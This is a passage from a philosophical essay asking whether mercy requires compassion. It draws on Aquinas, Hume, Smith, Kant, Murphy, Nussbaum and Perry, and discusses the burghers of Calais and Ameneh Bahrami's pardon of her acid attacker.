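Aquinas thinks a feeling that comes before the judgment obscures it, and that it is more praiseworthy to do a work of charity from reason than "from the mere passion of pity". A feeling that follows the judgment can make the act better. A strong will may carry the feelings along with it, in which case the feeling is a sign of the will's strength, or a person may deliberately rouse a feeling in order to act more promptly.

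By this standard, the calm judge is better than one who weeps for the thief first and then looks for reasons. Both rank below a judge who decides for good reasons and cares enough about the thief that the feeling follows. So Aquinas thinks feeling is necessary for complete human goodness but not for mercy as such. He apparently thinks even a human judge can perform a merciful act without it, as long as the thief's misery displeases the judge's will.

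Aquinas says that mercy "implies sorrow over the unhappiness of another", which a defender of the compassion account could cite. But he adds that this sorrow may be the will's displeasure, which need not be felt in the body. If all sorrow implies imperfection, God lacks even this displeasure, so what divine and human mercy share is love and its effect.

Aquinas's point about signs has a consequence he does not draw. If strong concern normally spills over into feeling in humans, then we have some reason to doubt how much a human judge cares if she never feels anything. But a lack of feeling would be no evidence of a lack of concern in a being with no sensitive appetite, because its concern could not spill over into feeling.

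### Mercy in the entrails

The Bible uses much more emotional language for mercy. In *Loving Kindness and Mercy*, the philosopher Cottingham starts with the two blind men in Matthew's gospel who beg Jesus for mercy. The Greek verb for his response, *splanchnizomai*, comes from the word for the entrails. Luke uses the same verb for the prodigal son's father, who sees his ruined son a long way off and runs to embrace him. In Exodus, God calls himself compassionate with a Hebrew word related to the word for womb. Cottingham concludes that mercy in these texts is an immediate response of the whole embodied person, quite unlike an intellectual decision to help.

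He contrasts this response with that of Angelo, the deputy in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. When Isabella begs him to pity her condemned brother, Angelo replies that he shows pity most when he shows justice, because then he pities people he does not know. Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House* similarly attends meetings about Africa while she neglects her husband and children.

In his account of mercy, Cottingham emphasizes how we take in another person's distress, and he ties this to the awareness that we too are fragile and need compassion. He does not think mercy is literally a matter of the bowels, since a sleeper's stomach can churn without any moral significance and a person can be deeply moved without any symptom in the gut. In effect, he makes Aquinas's second reason for human mercy, the thought that the same thing could happen to us, the central one. A God who cannot come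 to harm could not be merciful in that way. Cottingham doesn't discuss impassibility in the paper, and he ends by tracing the authority of mercy to a creator of "loving kindness and compassion".

Cottingham's examples are convincing, but they do not show that the characters' fault is a lack of feeling. Angelo has no concern for the man whose life he controls, and Mrs Jellyby has very little for the people in her house. An official who tore up that man's death warrant for the man's sake, without feeling compassion, would not share Angelo's fault. Cottingham could fairly reply that in humans, feeling usually draws our attention to a particular sufferer.

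For centuries, Christians called an impassible God merciful and saw no contradiction, but this is poor evidence that people recognise mercy without feeling. Ordinary believers also heard the parable of the prodigal son, in which the father is moved by compassion and runs to meet his child, and many of them probably imagined a God who felt something.

### Must a loving God suffer?

Thomas Weinandy, who defends the traditional doctrine of impassibility, writes in First Things' *Does God Suffer* that opinion began to shift towards the end of the nineteenth century, and that many, if not most, Christian theologians now take it as axiomatic that God can suffer. He lists Karl Barth, Jürgen Moltmann, Richard Swinburne and Wolterstorff among them. The older view still has defenders, and Affinity (2025) argues that the church has held it since the first centuries after the apostles.

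*Impassibility and the God Who Loves*, a 2015 blog post, quotes Wolterstorff's central thought: "GOD IS LOVE. That is why he suffers." To love our suffering world, he continues, is to suffer. If so, a God who cannot suffer cannot love. This is a serious problem for Aquinas, because he says God is merciful only because of love. Without love, God would have only the effect of mercy, like the clerk.

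The argument depends on the claim that loving someone who suffers is a kind of suffering. This is true of almost all human love, and Aquinas agrees that friends suffer along with each other. But he follows Aristotle in calling this one of the signs of friendship, and a thing can exist without its usual signs. Much of our grief for people we love also comes from fear and helplessness, and an omnipotent God is never helpless. A mother who has a cure that is certain to work for her child's fever may be calm while she gives it, and nobody would think she loved the child less.

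Calm is harder to accept when the harm has already happened. If the child had suffered for a year before the cure came, we would expect the mother to be sorry about that year, and if she weren't, we would wonder whether the child mattered to her. Wolterstorff's side can say that part of valuing someone is finding her ruin terrible. Aquinas can answer that God's will opposes the evil and acts to remove it. But he denies that God has even the sorrow that belongs to the will, so he cannot say that God grieves over the lost year in any sense. This seems to me a real weakness in his view because it makes God's love less full, though it does not show that God fails to will the creature's good.

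A related doubt is whether a being who has never suffered could understand the suffering it relieves. Anselm says that the senses exist for the sake of knowledge, so God, who knows everything, can in some way be said to feel. But his argument is about perception, so it won't satisfy anyone who suspects that only someone who has suffered in prison can understand what it is like.

Wolterstorff warns that giving up impassibility means also giving up God's independence of everything else, his changelessness and his eternity. Theologians may therefore have reasons for keeping or rejecting the doctrine that have nothing to do with mercy. The question for mercy is whether suffering is part of love or an effect of love on creatures who can be hurt. The example of the mother with the cure suggests that it is an effect, at least when those who love are looking ahead to what they can still do.

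Even if Aquinas is right that God shows mercy without emotion, his God still cares about the person he spares. He wills her good for her sake, as if she were his own. In Markosian's Mercy Court, he could truthfully tell her that he spared her out of love, though not that her misery had moved him. Markosian includes compassion in every analysis of mercy that he considers plausible, so on a strict reading God would not have shown her mercy. I suspect that many of the people he spared would say he had.

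Aquinas's God may also not be entirely without feeling. Aquinas attributes joy to God in the proper sense of the word and quotes Aristotle's remark that God rejoices. Joy without any bodily change may still be an experience. If it is, God feels something even though he does not feel compassion, and his mercy is not evidence that an agent with no emotional experience could care about anyone.

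## The condemned criminal: Hume and Smith on sympathy, and Kant's reply

Aquinas could describe mercy without compassion because he thought the will can love a person without help from the emotions. David Hume and Adam Smith held that moral judgment begins in feeling, but both distrusted the pity we feel for whoever happens to be in front of us and thought we have to correct such feelings before relying on them. Their views therefore give the compassion account less support than it might seem. Immanuel Kant went further and denied that acting from sympathy has any moral worth.

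### Pity at the scaffold

In Smith's theory, punishment starts from resentment, the anger that an injury provokes in the victim and in anyone who takes the victim's side. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he calls it "the safeguard of justice and the security of innocence". But it can fade just when the offender is about to be punished.

Smith imagines a criminal awaiting execution. Terror has broken his insolence and he no longer frightens anyone, so generous and humane people begin to pity him. The thought of what he is about to suffer extinguishes their resentment at the suffering he caused, and they want to pardon him, although "in all their cool hours" they thought he deserved to die. Smith says they then need to consider the interest of society. They remind themselves that "mercy to the guilty is cruelty to the innocent", and they set against their compassion for one man "a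 more enlarged compassion which they feel for mankind".

The crime and the criminal's guilt are the same as on the day of the verdict. The onlookers' feelings have changed because they can see him but not the people he hurt. If his victim's widow were standing beside the scaffold, some of them would probably feel differently again. Smith calls their pity a "weak and partial humanity", and it is partial because it depends on whom they can see.

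The onlookers' pity has some basis, though. A man who has become harmless and humble may be a better candidate for leniency than he was when he was arrested, and Livia made a similar point about Cinna. The onlookers may have noticed something relevant, but they can't tell from their pity how much it should count.

### How sympathy works

Hume and Smith both use "sympathy" for coming to share another person's feeling, whether it is pain, joy or anger. According to Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), I notice signs of your distress in your face and voice and form an idea of what you feel. Because you resemble me and I have a vivid sense of myself, the idea becomes livelier until it turns into the feeling itself. This happens more readily with people who are close to us or like us, so we naturally sympathize with them more.

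For Smith, sympathy depends more on imagination. I put myself in your situation and feel what I think I would feel there, so my feeling need not copy yours. Sverdlik (1999), in *Compassion and Sympathy as Moral Motivation*, illustrates the difference with a child who cries hysterically over a broken toy, when even a very sympathetic parent will not be equally upset. We can also feel sympathy for someone whose dementia has left her perfectly content, because we regard her condition as a misfortune even though she doesn't.

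According to Smith, we also judge people by this comparison of feelings. If I imagine your situation and find that I feel much as you do, I approve of your reaction. If your reaction is far stronger than anything I can share, I think it excessive. Suppose a baker wants a boy hanged for stealing a loaf. I can share some of his annoyance, but not enough to want the boy dead, so I conclude that the boy does not deserve to die. Sympathy thus limits punishment as well as giving rise to it.

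Real bystanders may be ignorant or biased, so Smith appeals to an imagined one, the impartial spectator. In the third part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he explains how we learn to consult this spectator. A person who grew up alone could no more think about the beauty of his own character than about that of his own face. Society gives him a mirror, because he judges other people, discovers that they judge him, and starts to imagine how his behaviour looks to them. When he examines his conduct, he divides himself into two people, a judge and a "pannel", the Scottish term for the accused. The imagined judge is better informed than the public, so we can take comfort in having deserved praise that nobody gave us.

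The judge who wept over the thief in our earlier example can apply this test by asking whether a stranger with no stake in the case, who had imagined the shopkeeper's position as well as the thief's, would share her sympathy. If so, she can trust it as grounds for leniency. If not, she may have been responding to the thief's manner and should discount the feeling.

### The sentinel who fell asleep

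Smith also discusses a sentinel who falls asleep on watch. The laws of war condemn him to death, because such carelessness could endanger the whole army. Smith thinks this severity may be necessary and therefore just. Yet a humane man needs all his firmness to inflict the penalty, because the offence arouses far too little resentment to make him want so dreadful a revenge. The same man applauds the death sentence of an ungrateful murderer and would be enraged if the murderer escaped.

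Smith uses the contrast to argue that we don't usually punish for the sake of society. If we did, the two executions would seem equally fitting. But the sentinel is also a harder case for mercy than the murderer. People who pity the murderer forget his victims, whereas the sentinel may have hurt no one, so even an impartial spectator would still pity him. Smith says the humane man regards the sentinel as an unfortunate victim and would be glad to save him, but must still give him up for the safety of the many.

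So even well-founded sympathy does not settle whether to be merciful. An officer who feels it must still ask what will happen to the watch if he spares this sentinel. If the enemy is a hundred miles away and the man had marched for two days without sleep, sparing him may well have no effect on the watch, and then the officer has no good reason to resist his pity. Smith does not consider this possibility.

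### Is the correction still a feeling?

Smith can be read as saying that onlookers correct their pity either with a wider compassion or with a principle. On the first reading, one feeling overrides another, and defenders of the compassion account can treat both as parts of the same humane outlook. On the second, who receives mercy depends on a principle.

One reason to think the corrective is a feeling is that Smith calls it a compassion and has a theory of how we come to feel it. Someone who loses one guinea out of a thousand cares about that guinea, not about the thousand. Similarly, our regard for a multitude is made up of our regard for each person in it. This regard doesn't require affection, only the fellow-feeling we have with anyone because he is a fellow creature. On this theory, the "enlarged compassion" would be ordinary compassion for a great many people, including those whom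 the next murderer might kill.

But Smith also says that we feel very little for strangers, whose misery matters less to us than a small convenience of our own. Such faint concern for future victims whom nobody has met seems unlikely to outweigh pity for a terrified man at the gallows. Elsewhere, Smith describes a man who sleeps soundly after hearing that an earthquake has destroyed China, though the prospect of losing his little finger would keep him awake. Yet the man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith says that "reason, principle, conscience" restrain him, rather than the soft power of humanity. Smith is explaining there how we resist selfishness, but sympathy for distant people is just as weak when it competes with pity.

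Hume says we correct our sympathies much as we correct for distance when we judge an object's size, by adopting a point of view that others can share. He admits that this correction often changes our judgments and words but not our passions. On his view, a judge could therefore decide that a prisoner she dislikes ought to have a lighter sentence without ever warming to him. If mercy requires felt compassion, she would not have shown him mercy.

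Hume would insist that she still owes her standards to feeling, since nobody would care about a common point of view if people never felt anything for one another. He seems right about where the standards come from. But the compassion account is about what moves a particular judge to spare a particular person, and Hume allows that a judge can make that decision without the feeling.

Hume also thought that humanity and justice can conflict, and he gave priority to justice. In the *Treatise*, a good man who returns a great fortune to a miser acts justly, though the public is worse off. Rules of property benefit everyone only if people keep them even when a particular case turns out badly. *Mercy and Criminal Justice* (1992), a defence of merciful judges, argues that if humanity matters less than justice, a judge who defers to humanity is making a mistake, and mercy cannot be a virtue. The article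 also denies that Hume's own theory of the virtues justifies this ranking. Hume was thinking mostly about rights that depend on convention, not about what criminals deserve, so his priority rule doesn't apply directly to sentencing.

Smith comes close to assigning some acts to feeling and others to duty. He thinks kindness should come from affection, and that gratitude offered from a cold sense of duty repays a benefactor poorly. He thinks we should punish reluctantly, from a sense that the punishment is proper. Clemency is a kindness done in the course of punishing, so neither view quite fits it.

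### The man who helps without sympathy

Kant's best-known discussion of sympathy is in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in a passage that Sverdlik quotes at length. Kant first describes people who enjoy spreading happiness. He calls their help right and amiable but says it has no genuine moral worth, because it comes from inclination. He then supposes that one of these people suffers a grief that destroys his sympathy for others. The man can still help, and he tears himself out of his "deadly insensibility" to do so purely from duty. His action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant also imagines a man who is cold by nature and indifferent to other people's suffering, perhaps because he bears his own patiently. If this man helps from duty, his character has the highest worth.

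Kant thinks that rational beings feel respect for the moral law, so his cold man has some feeling, but none for the person he helps.

Sverdlik considers three reasons that Kant and his followers have given for ranking duty above sympathy. One is that sympathy is unreliable. It fades, and it depends on things like a person's looks, which is why charities put appealing children on their posters. A park ranger may feel no sympathy for a visitor who wandered off the trail without a map, and still have to rescue him. Sverdlik doubts that the sense of duty is always available either, and he points out that sympathy may be valuable when we feel it even if we sometimes don't.

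Another complaint is that sympathy leads people to act wrongly, as when a juror feels sorry for a plaintiff and votes for her against the evidence. But duty has also led people to do terrible things. And those who admire sympathy don't claim that good character consists of sympathy alone, so they can agree that it needs limits.

Barbara Herman, who makes the subtlest argument, argues that someone who helps only out of sympathy is not interested in whether helping is right, so if it is right, that is luck. Sverdlik replies by comparing two cases. If a horoscope tells me to give a hundred dollars to the fourth person who enters the room, and she turns out to need it for medical care, I have done right by accident. If I give it to her because I know she needs medical care and feel for her, I am responding to the fact that makes helping right.

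This also applies to sentencing. A judge who favours whichever prisoner moves her most is right only by luck. But a judge moved by the thief's deprived childhood is responding to one of the facts that the calm judge cites as reasons, so compassion may sometimes be a form of good judgment.

Sverdlik then turns to philosophers who think sympathy is superior. Henry Sidgwick found something "harsh and dry" in benefits conferred without affection. Bernard Williams suggested that a person in need may want "some human gesture" rather than the application of a principle. Sverdlik imagines collapsing in a strange city and waking to find two people looking after him equally well, one from compassion and the other from duty. He says he would be equally grateful to both.

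Williams might reply that the example involves only physical needs. Sverdlik therefore considers the baseball player Jackie Robinson, who endured racist abuse during his first year in the major leagues. In Boston, opposing players began to heckle his white teammate Pee Wee Reese, who walked over and put a hand on Robinson's shoulder. Robinson later remembered the gesture but not what Reese had said. To test whether the gesture would have been worth less if Reese had acted from duty, Sverdlik imagines a similar scene in an office, in which the man who makes the gesture is emotionally numb because of family troubles. The colleague he supports knows about the numbness, but also knows that the man understands the injustice and is committed to standing by him. Sverdlik suspects that the colleague would be no less pleased. On this view, recipients value the understanding and commitment, and feelings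 matter because they are usually good evidence of both.

Sverdlik admits that he isn't certain, and his example leaves room for doubt. The numb man presumably felt things before his troubles began, and his colleague may be relying on that history. Kant's cold man has no such history, so the example doesn't show whether his gesture would be as welcome.

Duty also raises a problem specific to mercy. If the calm judge tells the thief, "I gave you five years because duty required it," she seems to be describing justice. Kant's benefactor can avoid this problem because the duty to help others leaves him some choice about whom to help and how much, a choice Kant does not allow judges. The benefactor's help can therefore be both dutiful and a gift.

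### The slipperiest right

Kant discusses punishment in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). One of his targets is Cesare Beccaria, an Italian reformer who had argued that capital punishment is unjust because nobody would agree to a social contract that put his own life at the state's disposal. In the Victorian translation, *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, Kant says that the "compassionate sentimentality of a humane feeling" led Beccaria to this view. Kant's counter-argument, which has nothing to do with compassion, is that a criminal suffers punishment because he willed a punishable act, not because he willed the punishment.

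The jibe about sentimentality is also misplaced, because Beccaria disapproved of pardons. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, he says that clemency has no place in a perfect system of law, where penalties are mild and procedure is regular. He accepts that pardons are necessary where the laws are cruel, but regards each one as a tacit admission that the law is bad. Whatever he felt for the condemned, he wanted to make the law milder for everyone so that no one would need a ruler's pardon.

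Kant thinks a court must punish a criminal solely because he has committed a crime, and as much as the crime deserves. He scorns a proposal to spare condemned prisoners who agree to dangerous medical experiments. He says that even if islanders decided to disband their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in prison. Duindam explains in *How can punishment be justified?* that the argument depends on equality. If a classmate dashes off an essay in an hour and gets the same grade as you do for weeks of work, you may object even though your own grade is fair. Kant similarly thinks that equally wicked criminals must receive equal punishments.

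Kant therefore calls the right to pardon the "most delicate" of the sovereign's rights, or in a more recent translation the "slipperiest". A sovereign can use it to display the splendour of his majesty and do great wrong in the process. The first of Kant's arguments that Poama lists in *From Majesty to Justice?* is that a pardon prevents a deserved punishment. But Kant is also concerned about victims. He says the sovereign should never pardon crimes that subjects commit against one another, because letting the offenders go would be the greatest wrong to the subjects. This is close to Smith's line about cruelty to the innocent, but Kant doesn't appeal to an enlarged compassion to support it.

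Kant holds that the sovereign may pardon only treason, because it is an injury to himself, and only if the pardon would not endanger the people. Augustus's pardon of Cinna might pass this test. Cinna had plotted against Augustus personally, and if Seneca is right about what followed, sparing him made the state safer. Kant agrees on this point with Aquinas, who thought a person could pardon an offence against himself as a kind of gift.

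Kant allows one more exception. If a murder has so many accomplices that executing them all would leave the state short of subjects and expose the public to a spectacle of slaughter, the sovereign may deport them instead. Kant calls this an act of grace. But the sovereign is lenient in order to protect the state's population and the public's sensibilities, not to benefit the murderers, so this isn't mercy.

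### Kant's duty to visit the sick

Kant gives compassion a larger role in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the other half of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, than the *Groundwork* and the last murderer might suggest. He says that although we have no duty to share other people's suffering, we have an indirect duty to cultivate our compassionate feelings. He thinks we should seek out the places where poor people live, and should not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful feelings. Nature gave us these feelings, he says, to do what the thought of duty alone "would not accomplish".

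That is a considerable concession from someone who had praised the cold benefactor. One way to reconcile the passages is to say that principle gives an action its moral worth, while feeling helps a person notice what needs doing and then do it. Lawrence Blum, a critic of Kant whom Sverdlik discusses, gives the example of a sympathetic subway passenger, who is more likely than others to see that someone is tired and needs a seat. A judge who had spent time in a prison might better understand what five extra years would mean. For Kant, as for Aquinas, feeling is valuable in human beings when it serves good judgment.

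Kant remains hostile to pity. If I let a suffering person's pain infect me when I can't help him, he says, two people suffer instead of one, and there can be no duty to add to the world's misery. He also thinks that helping people out of *Barmherzigkeit*, a word that can mean pity or mercy, insults them, because he understands it as benevolence towards someone unworthy.

In a passage Duindam quotes, Kant says that people have a duty to be forgiving, partly because each of us has enough guilt to need pardon, and that no one may punish out of hatred. But he adds that forgiving must not mean meekly tolerating wrongs. Kant would therefore approve of a widow forgiving her husband's murderer, but would still want the murderer hanged.

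### Murphy and Nussbaum

Some modern philosophers have tried to keep what is attractive about compassion without letting it decide criminal cases. Jeffrie Murphy begins from a commonly held view that mercy gets part of its value from a character disposed to act from love or compassion while keeping sight of justice. He then asks where such a character should express itself. *Mercy and Legal Justice* (1986) argues that a judge should focus on what justice requires, "not on what he may be prompted out of compassion to do". Murphy worries that a judge absorbed in one offender's plight will forget his duty to protect everyone's rights. He repeated the argument in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton.

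Murphy thinks judges should consider facts that bear on what an offender deserves, rather than apply rules mechanically, but should ignore race and the ability to bribe. He also allows that a head of state, unlike a judge, might legitimately pardon someone for the good of the community. But here too, compassion for the prisoner is not the reason for the decision.

Outside the criminal courts he gives compassion a larger role. He accepts a suggestion that a just person should temper her character with mercy, understood as an openness to being moved by other people's plight, so that she does not always insist on her rights. This view uses compassion to explain the merciful person more than the merciful act. In later work he puts more emphasis on character, arguing that mercy and justice conflict less if we ask what a merciful disposition is than if we think of mercy as a gift. Someone with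 that disposition might impose a deserved sentence but refuse to let the prison degrade the prisoner.

Martha Nussbaum is more willing to allow mercy in court. "Equity and Mercy" (1993) draws on Aristotle's idea of equity and Seneca's idea of clemency, and compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel. The reader follows a character's life closely enough to see the obstacles and bad luck behind a terrible act, and need not deny that it was terrible. Nussbaum's judge has to use imagination, but it is less clear that she has to feel anything in particular. According to Sverdlik, Nussbaum regards the bodily feelings that accompany compassion as inessential to it. If the other sensations are inessential too, the numb man in the office acts from compassion, and "compassion" means a way of understanding someone's misfortune and caring about it, which the calm judge might well have.

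Nussbaum also follows Aristotle in tying compassion to the thought that we could suffer the same loss, which was Aquinas's second reason for human mercy. Sverdlik objects that this can't be a strict requirement. Thucydides reports that people who had recovered from the plague at Athens, and knew they were immune, felt more compassion for the sick. A judge doesn't have to fear prison to pity someone she sends there, though she does need some understanding of what it is like.

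### Can anyone pity the guilty?

Aristotle's definition of pity causes more trouble. In the *Rhetoric* (2.8) he says pity is pain at the sight of a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it. But clemency is for people who have done wrong and deserve punishment. If pity presupposes undeserved suffering, it seems that nobody who believes an offender guilty can pity her, and that compassion can't move anyone to show clemency.

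One reply is that the offender's earlier suffering was undeserved. Nussbaum's novel-reading judge can accept that the thief deserves her sentence and still pity the child she was, who didn't deserve to go hungry. This explains how compassion arises, but not why it should shorten the sentence. If the thief's childhood made her less to blame, Smart's objection applies again, and if it did not, the judge pities a child who can no longer benefit from it.

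Another reply is that the punishment itself can cause the undeserved suffering. Claudia Card argued in 1972 that an offender deserves mercy when misfortunes particular to him would otherwise make him suffer unusually more, on the whole, than his character deserves. An old, sick prisoner may suffer far more from five years in a cell than a healthy one. Murphy answers that this makes mercy part of justice, and he seems to be right. Both replies keep Aristotle's definition of pity but give up the idea that mercy goes beyond what the offender deserves.

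It is better to reject the definition. Sverdlik gives the example of a prisoner's spouse who may fully accept that the sentence is deserved and still feel for the person serving it. Smith's onlookers pity a man whose execution they regarded as just, and nothing in the scene suggests that they have come to doubt his guilt. In *Murphy on Mercy*, Steiker (2008) mentions a real case that Murphy discussed, George W. Bush's refusal as governor of Texas to spare Karla Faye Tucker, who had committed murder and later became a devout Christian in prison. Many of the people who asked Bush to spare her had no doubt that she was guilty.

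A defender of Aristotle could say that these people feel something other than pity. In the *Poetics*, Aristotle denies that a villain's downfall arouses pity but allows that it may appeal to our human feeling, though scholars disagree about whether he means sympathy for the villain or satisfaction at seeing him fall. But renaming the feeling would not help the objection, because the compassion account needs only "compassion, or a like feeling". The spouse meets that requirement by being moved by the prisoner's suffering and wanting to relieve it for the prisoner's sake.

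Whether people deserve their suffering still affects how much sympathy we feel for them. Sverdlik observes that sympathy for people who harm themselves declines as we come to think they chose freely, and something similar is probably true of criminals. Aristotle may have been describing when an orator can easily arouse pity, and mistaken a strong tendency for part of the definition of pity.

The compassion account survives the objection, but only because we can feel compassion for people who deserve their punishment. We can feel it for the murderer as well as the sentinel, and someone who feels it for both still needs a reason to spare one and not the other. That is consistent with the compassion account, which concerns what must move a merciful person, not whom she should spare. Perry's counterexamples, in which people spare someone they do not pity, are a more serious problem for it.

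## The burghers of Calais and Ameneh Bahrami: sparing people one does not pity

Philosophers often assume, as Murphy and Markosian do, that mercy has to come from compassion. Perry knows of nobody who has argued for this, and he argues against it with two cases. In one, a medieval king spares six men because his wife asks him to. In the other, an Iranian woman stops a doctor from blinding the man who blinded her. Perry thinks the king and the woman both showed mercy without feeling any compassion for the people they spared.

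### Six men with nooses around their necks

In 1346, near the start of the Hundred Years War, Edward III of England laid siege to Calais. The town held out longer than anyone expected, and when it surrendered he wanted to sack it. He eventually settled for a smaller revenge, in which six burghers, or leading citizens, had to walk out with nooses around their necks, and six men volunteered.

Perry takes the story from the chronicler Jean Froissart. Edward was still angry and ordered the men's execution. His queen, Philippa, fell on her knees and begged him to be merciful for the sake of Christ and "for your love for me". Edward gave in grudgingly. He said he wished she had been anywhere else but could not refuse her, and gave her the men to do with as she pleased. Philippa fed and clothed them and sent them safely out of the camp.

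Froissart was a child when Calais fell and may have embellished the scene, but Perry only needs a story that could be true. Edward cared about Philippa, and nothing suggests that he cared about the burghers. Perry adds that such pleas are quite ordinary. People often ask someone to show mercy to a daughter or friend for the asker's sake, and this can work even on a person who feels nothing for the daughter or friend.

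### The woman who stopped the doctor

In 2004 Majid Movahedi blinded Ameneh Bahrami by throwing acid in her face. She had known him at university in Tehran and had repeatedly refused to marry him. Iranian law allows the victim of such an injury to demand or waive *qisas*, retribution in kind. In an interview about ten years after the attack, preserved in News Sniffer's *Ameneh Bahrami*, she said that the judge had intended to sentence Movahedi to death but that she wanted him blinded instead. The court first allowed her only one of his eyes, because the law values a woman at half a man. According to Iran Times' *Acid-scarred woman lets attacker off with eyesight*, she told the judge that a person can still live with one eye, and the court granted her both if she gave up her compensation.

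On 31 July 2011, officials took Movahedi to a hospital for the punishment. PRI's *Iranian acid victim spares her attacker from same fate* (2011) describes the scene, which state television broadcast. Movahedi waited on his knees and wept while a doctor prepared to put acid in his eyes. The doctor asked Bahrami what she wanted to do, and she said, "I forgave him, I forgave him." Movahedi called her "very generous".

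### The reasons she gave

Bahrami gave reporters many reasons, and they do not all fit together.

Some of Bahrami's reasons were religious. Iran Human Rights' *Acid Blinding Punishment Stopped in Tehran* reports her saying that God speaks of retribution in the Koran but also recommends pardon, which is greater. Ramadan, when Iranians often grant pardons, was about to begin. In RFE/RL's *Iranian woman spares attacker acid punishment* (2011), she called pardoning "one of the highest moral standards". She also said it is best to pardon when one is in a position of power.

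Some of Bahrami's reasons for sparing her attacker concerned Iran. "I did it for my country," she says in the BBC's *Iranian sentenced to blinding for acid attack pardoned*, explaining that other countries were watching to see what Iranians would do. She called this international interest one reason among others, according to The Irish Times' *Woman victim of acid attack spares assailant from blinding*. Radio Zamaneh's *Bahrami spares her assailant blinding by acid* also lists her family's contentment and her own inner peace.

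Money may have played a part in the pardon. Amnesty International's *Iran must drop ‘eye for an eye’ retribution after acid-blinding pardon* (2011) states that Bahrami pardoned Movahedi in exchange for compensation. In May she had asked for two million euros to give up the blinding, though she later said she had only wanted to expose how little human rights organisations had done for her. After the pardon she still wanted about €150,000 for medical treatment. In The Independent's *Blinded by acid, now denied compensation for showing her attacker mercy*, she says officials then told her she had lost her right to the money by pardoning him, which she had not realised. She seems to have thought Movahedi owed her compensation whether or not she spared his eyes.

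In the later interview she gave a more personal reason. "I couldn't do it", she said, because she could not have lived with it for the rest of her life and would have "suffered and burned twice".

Perry quotes only her remark about the world watching, and claims that she gives no sign there "or elsewhere" of acting from compassion, pity or love. Most of what she said supports him. When a newspaper asked her in May whether she felt any sorrow that a person would go blind, she answered that she had been waiting for years and that it was her "ultimate wish", according to Radio Zamaneh's *2 million euros to stop blinding sentence by judiciary*. Just after sparing Movahedi, she told RFE/RL that he "hasn't changed one bit" and should stay in prison until he died. She later recalled that he had sworn at her while staff prepared him, and that when he fell at her feet she told him to go away and never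 say her name again.

Two of her remarks make Perry's claim look slightly too strong. The day before the blinding was due in May, she said she was very happy, but added that "we are both losers because we have both suffered greatly". She at least recognised that Movahedi had suffered. Her remark that she could not have lived with blinding him is harder to interpret. It sounds more like horror at doing such a thing than compassion for him, and people can feel that horror about hurting someone they hate. It resembles the reluctance to cause pain that Aquinas thought characteristic of clemency. But she knew better than almost anyone what she would be doing to him, and some fellow-feeling may have contributed to the horror. She may also have been unwilling to admit to pitying him. The evidence suggests that compassion did not move her, but does not rule it out.

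If Perry is right about both cases, they count against the claim that mercy requires compassion for the person spared. But they leave open whether someone with no emotions could show mercy, because Edward loved his wife and Bahrami couldn't bear the thought of what she was about to do.

### Perry's conditions

Perry published a much-revised version of *Mercy* in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2018. In the earlier draft, someone shows mercy only if all of these conditions hold:

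1. The giver can treat the recipient harshly or leniently, and leniency would prevent or relieve more harm.
2. Nobody else effectively constrains the choice.
3. The giver's dominant motivation is at first to be harsh.
4. The giver then has a change of mind.
5. The giver acts leniently.
6. The giver does so with the intention of preventing or relieving harm to the recipient.

Edward could have killed the burghers but let them live, and Bahrami could have had Movahedi blinded but let him keep his sight. Both cases clearly meet the conditions that the person had a harsher option and acted leniently. It is harder to tell whether they meet the other conditions for mercy.

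### Being at someone's mercy

Perry's condition about outside constraint rests on the idea that nobody can show you mercy unless you are at their mercy. He explains this using the work of republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who think a person is unfree when subject to someone else's arbitrary power. Frank Lovett, another republican, holds that power stops being arbitrary when outside constraints on it are likely to work. A power-holder's own conscience is not such a constraint, and neither is an unenforced law.

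This covers the pirate and his captive, and it also explains why I can be safe from you even when no rule restrains you. I am not at your mercy if I know your embarrassing secrets and will publish them if you hurt me, or if I am charming enough to reliably get you to do whatever I like.

The charmer raises a problem for the Calais case. If Edward could not refuse Philippa, then she controlled what happened to the burghers, and by Perry's standard they were not at the king's mercy. Perry can reply that "I cannot refuse you" is only a manner of speaking. In Froissart, Edward had just refused the same request from his knights, and since he gave way to Philippa grudgingly, he could presumably have refused her too. Perry needs Philippa to have influenced Edward without controlling him, as many spouses do.

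In Bahrami's case the possible constraint is the Iranian state. Judiciary officials had repeatedly urged her to take money instead, and the authorities had halted the blinding in May without an official reason. Iran Times reports that many people in Tehran assumed the July scene was scripted and that the judiciary had set a date only after she promised not to go through with it. They doubted that officials would let cameras film a blinding, and noted that nobody had sedated Movahedi, although the court had ordered sedation. Tehran's prosecutor insisted that the judiciary had been serious.

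If the sceptics were right, nothing that happened in the hospital was up to Bahrami, and her real decision was an earlier promise, perhaps made under pressure. But suppose she believed the choice was hers, and the officials privately meant to intervene if she said yes. On Perry's wording she would not have shown mercy, because an effective constraint existed whether or not she knew of it. The blogger Hopeless Generalist imagines a judge who believes the law allows five to ten years when it actually requires exactly five. The judge chooses five out of compassion, and the blogger calls this merciful because she thought she could have been harsher. The blogger's view is more plausible than Perry's condition, because Bahrami would have made the same decision for the same reasons whatever the officials had secretly planned.

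### The duellist who left the iron on

To show why the intention matters, Perry imagines a duel. Your opponent has her sword at your throat, but at the last second she remembers that she left the iron on at home and runs off. She freely chose the option that was better for you, but she did not show you mercy.

One explanation is that the duellist felt no compassion for you. A supporter of the compassion account might then allow that other warm feelings can also make leniency merciful, and say that Edward's love for Philippa did so. Perry rules this out by changing the example so that the duellist runs off because she has remembered that she left her child in the car. She acts out of love, but you still haven't received mercy.

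Edward and the duellist both act for the sake of a third person. On Perry's account, they differ because Edward can please Philippa only by sparing the burghers, so he has to aim at their survival, even if only as a means. The duellist doesn't need you to survive. Her plan would have worked even if you had tripped and fallen on your own sword as she ran to the car, whereas Edward's would have failed if a guard had killed the burghers on their way out.

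Brien, whose intention account Perry adopts, wrote in 1995 that mercy must aim at relieving the dire situation of the person who receives it, but he allowed that the "ultimate beneficiary" might be someone else. On this account, Edward could act mercifully in order to please the queen.

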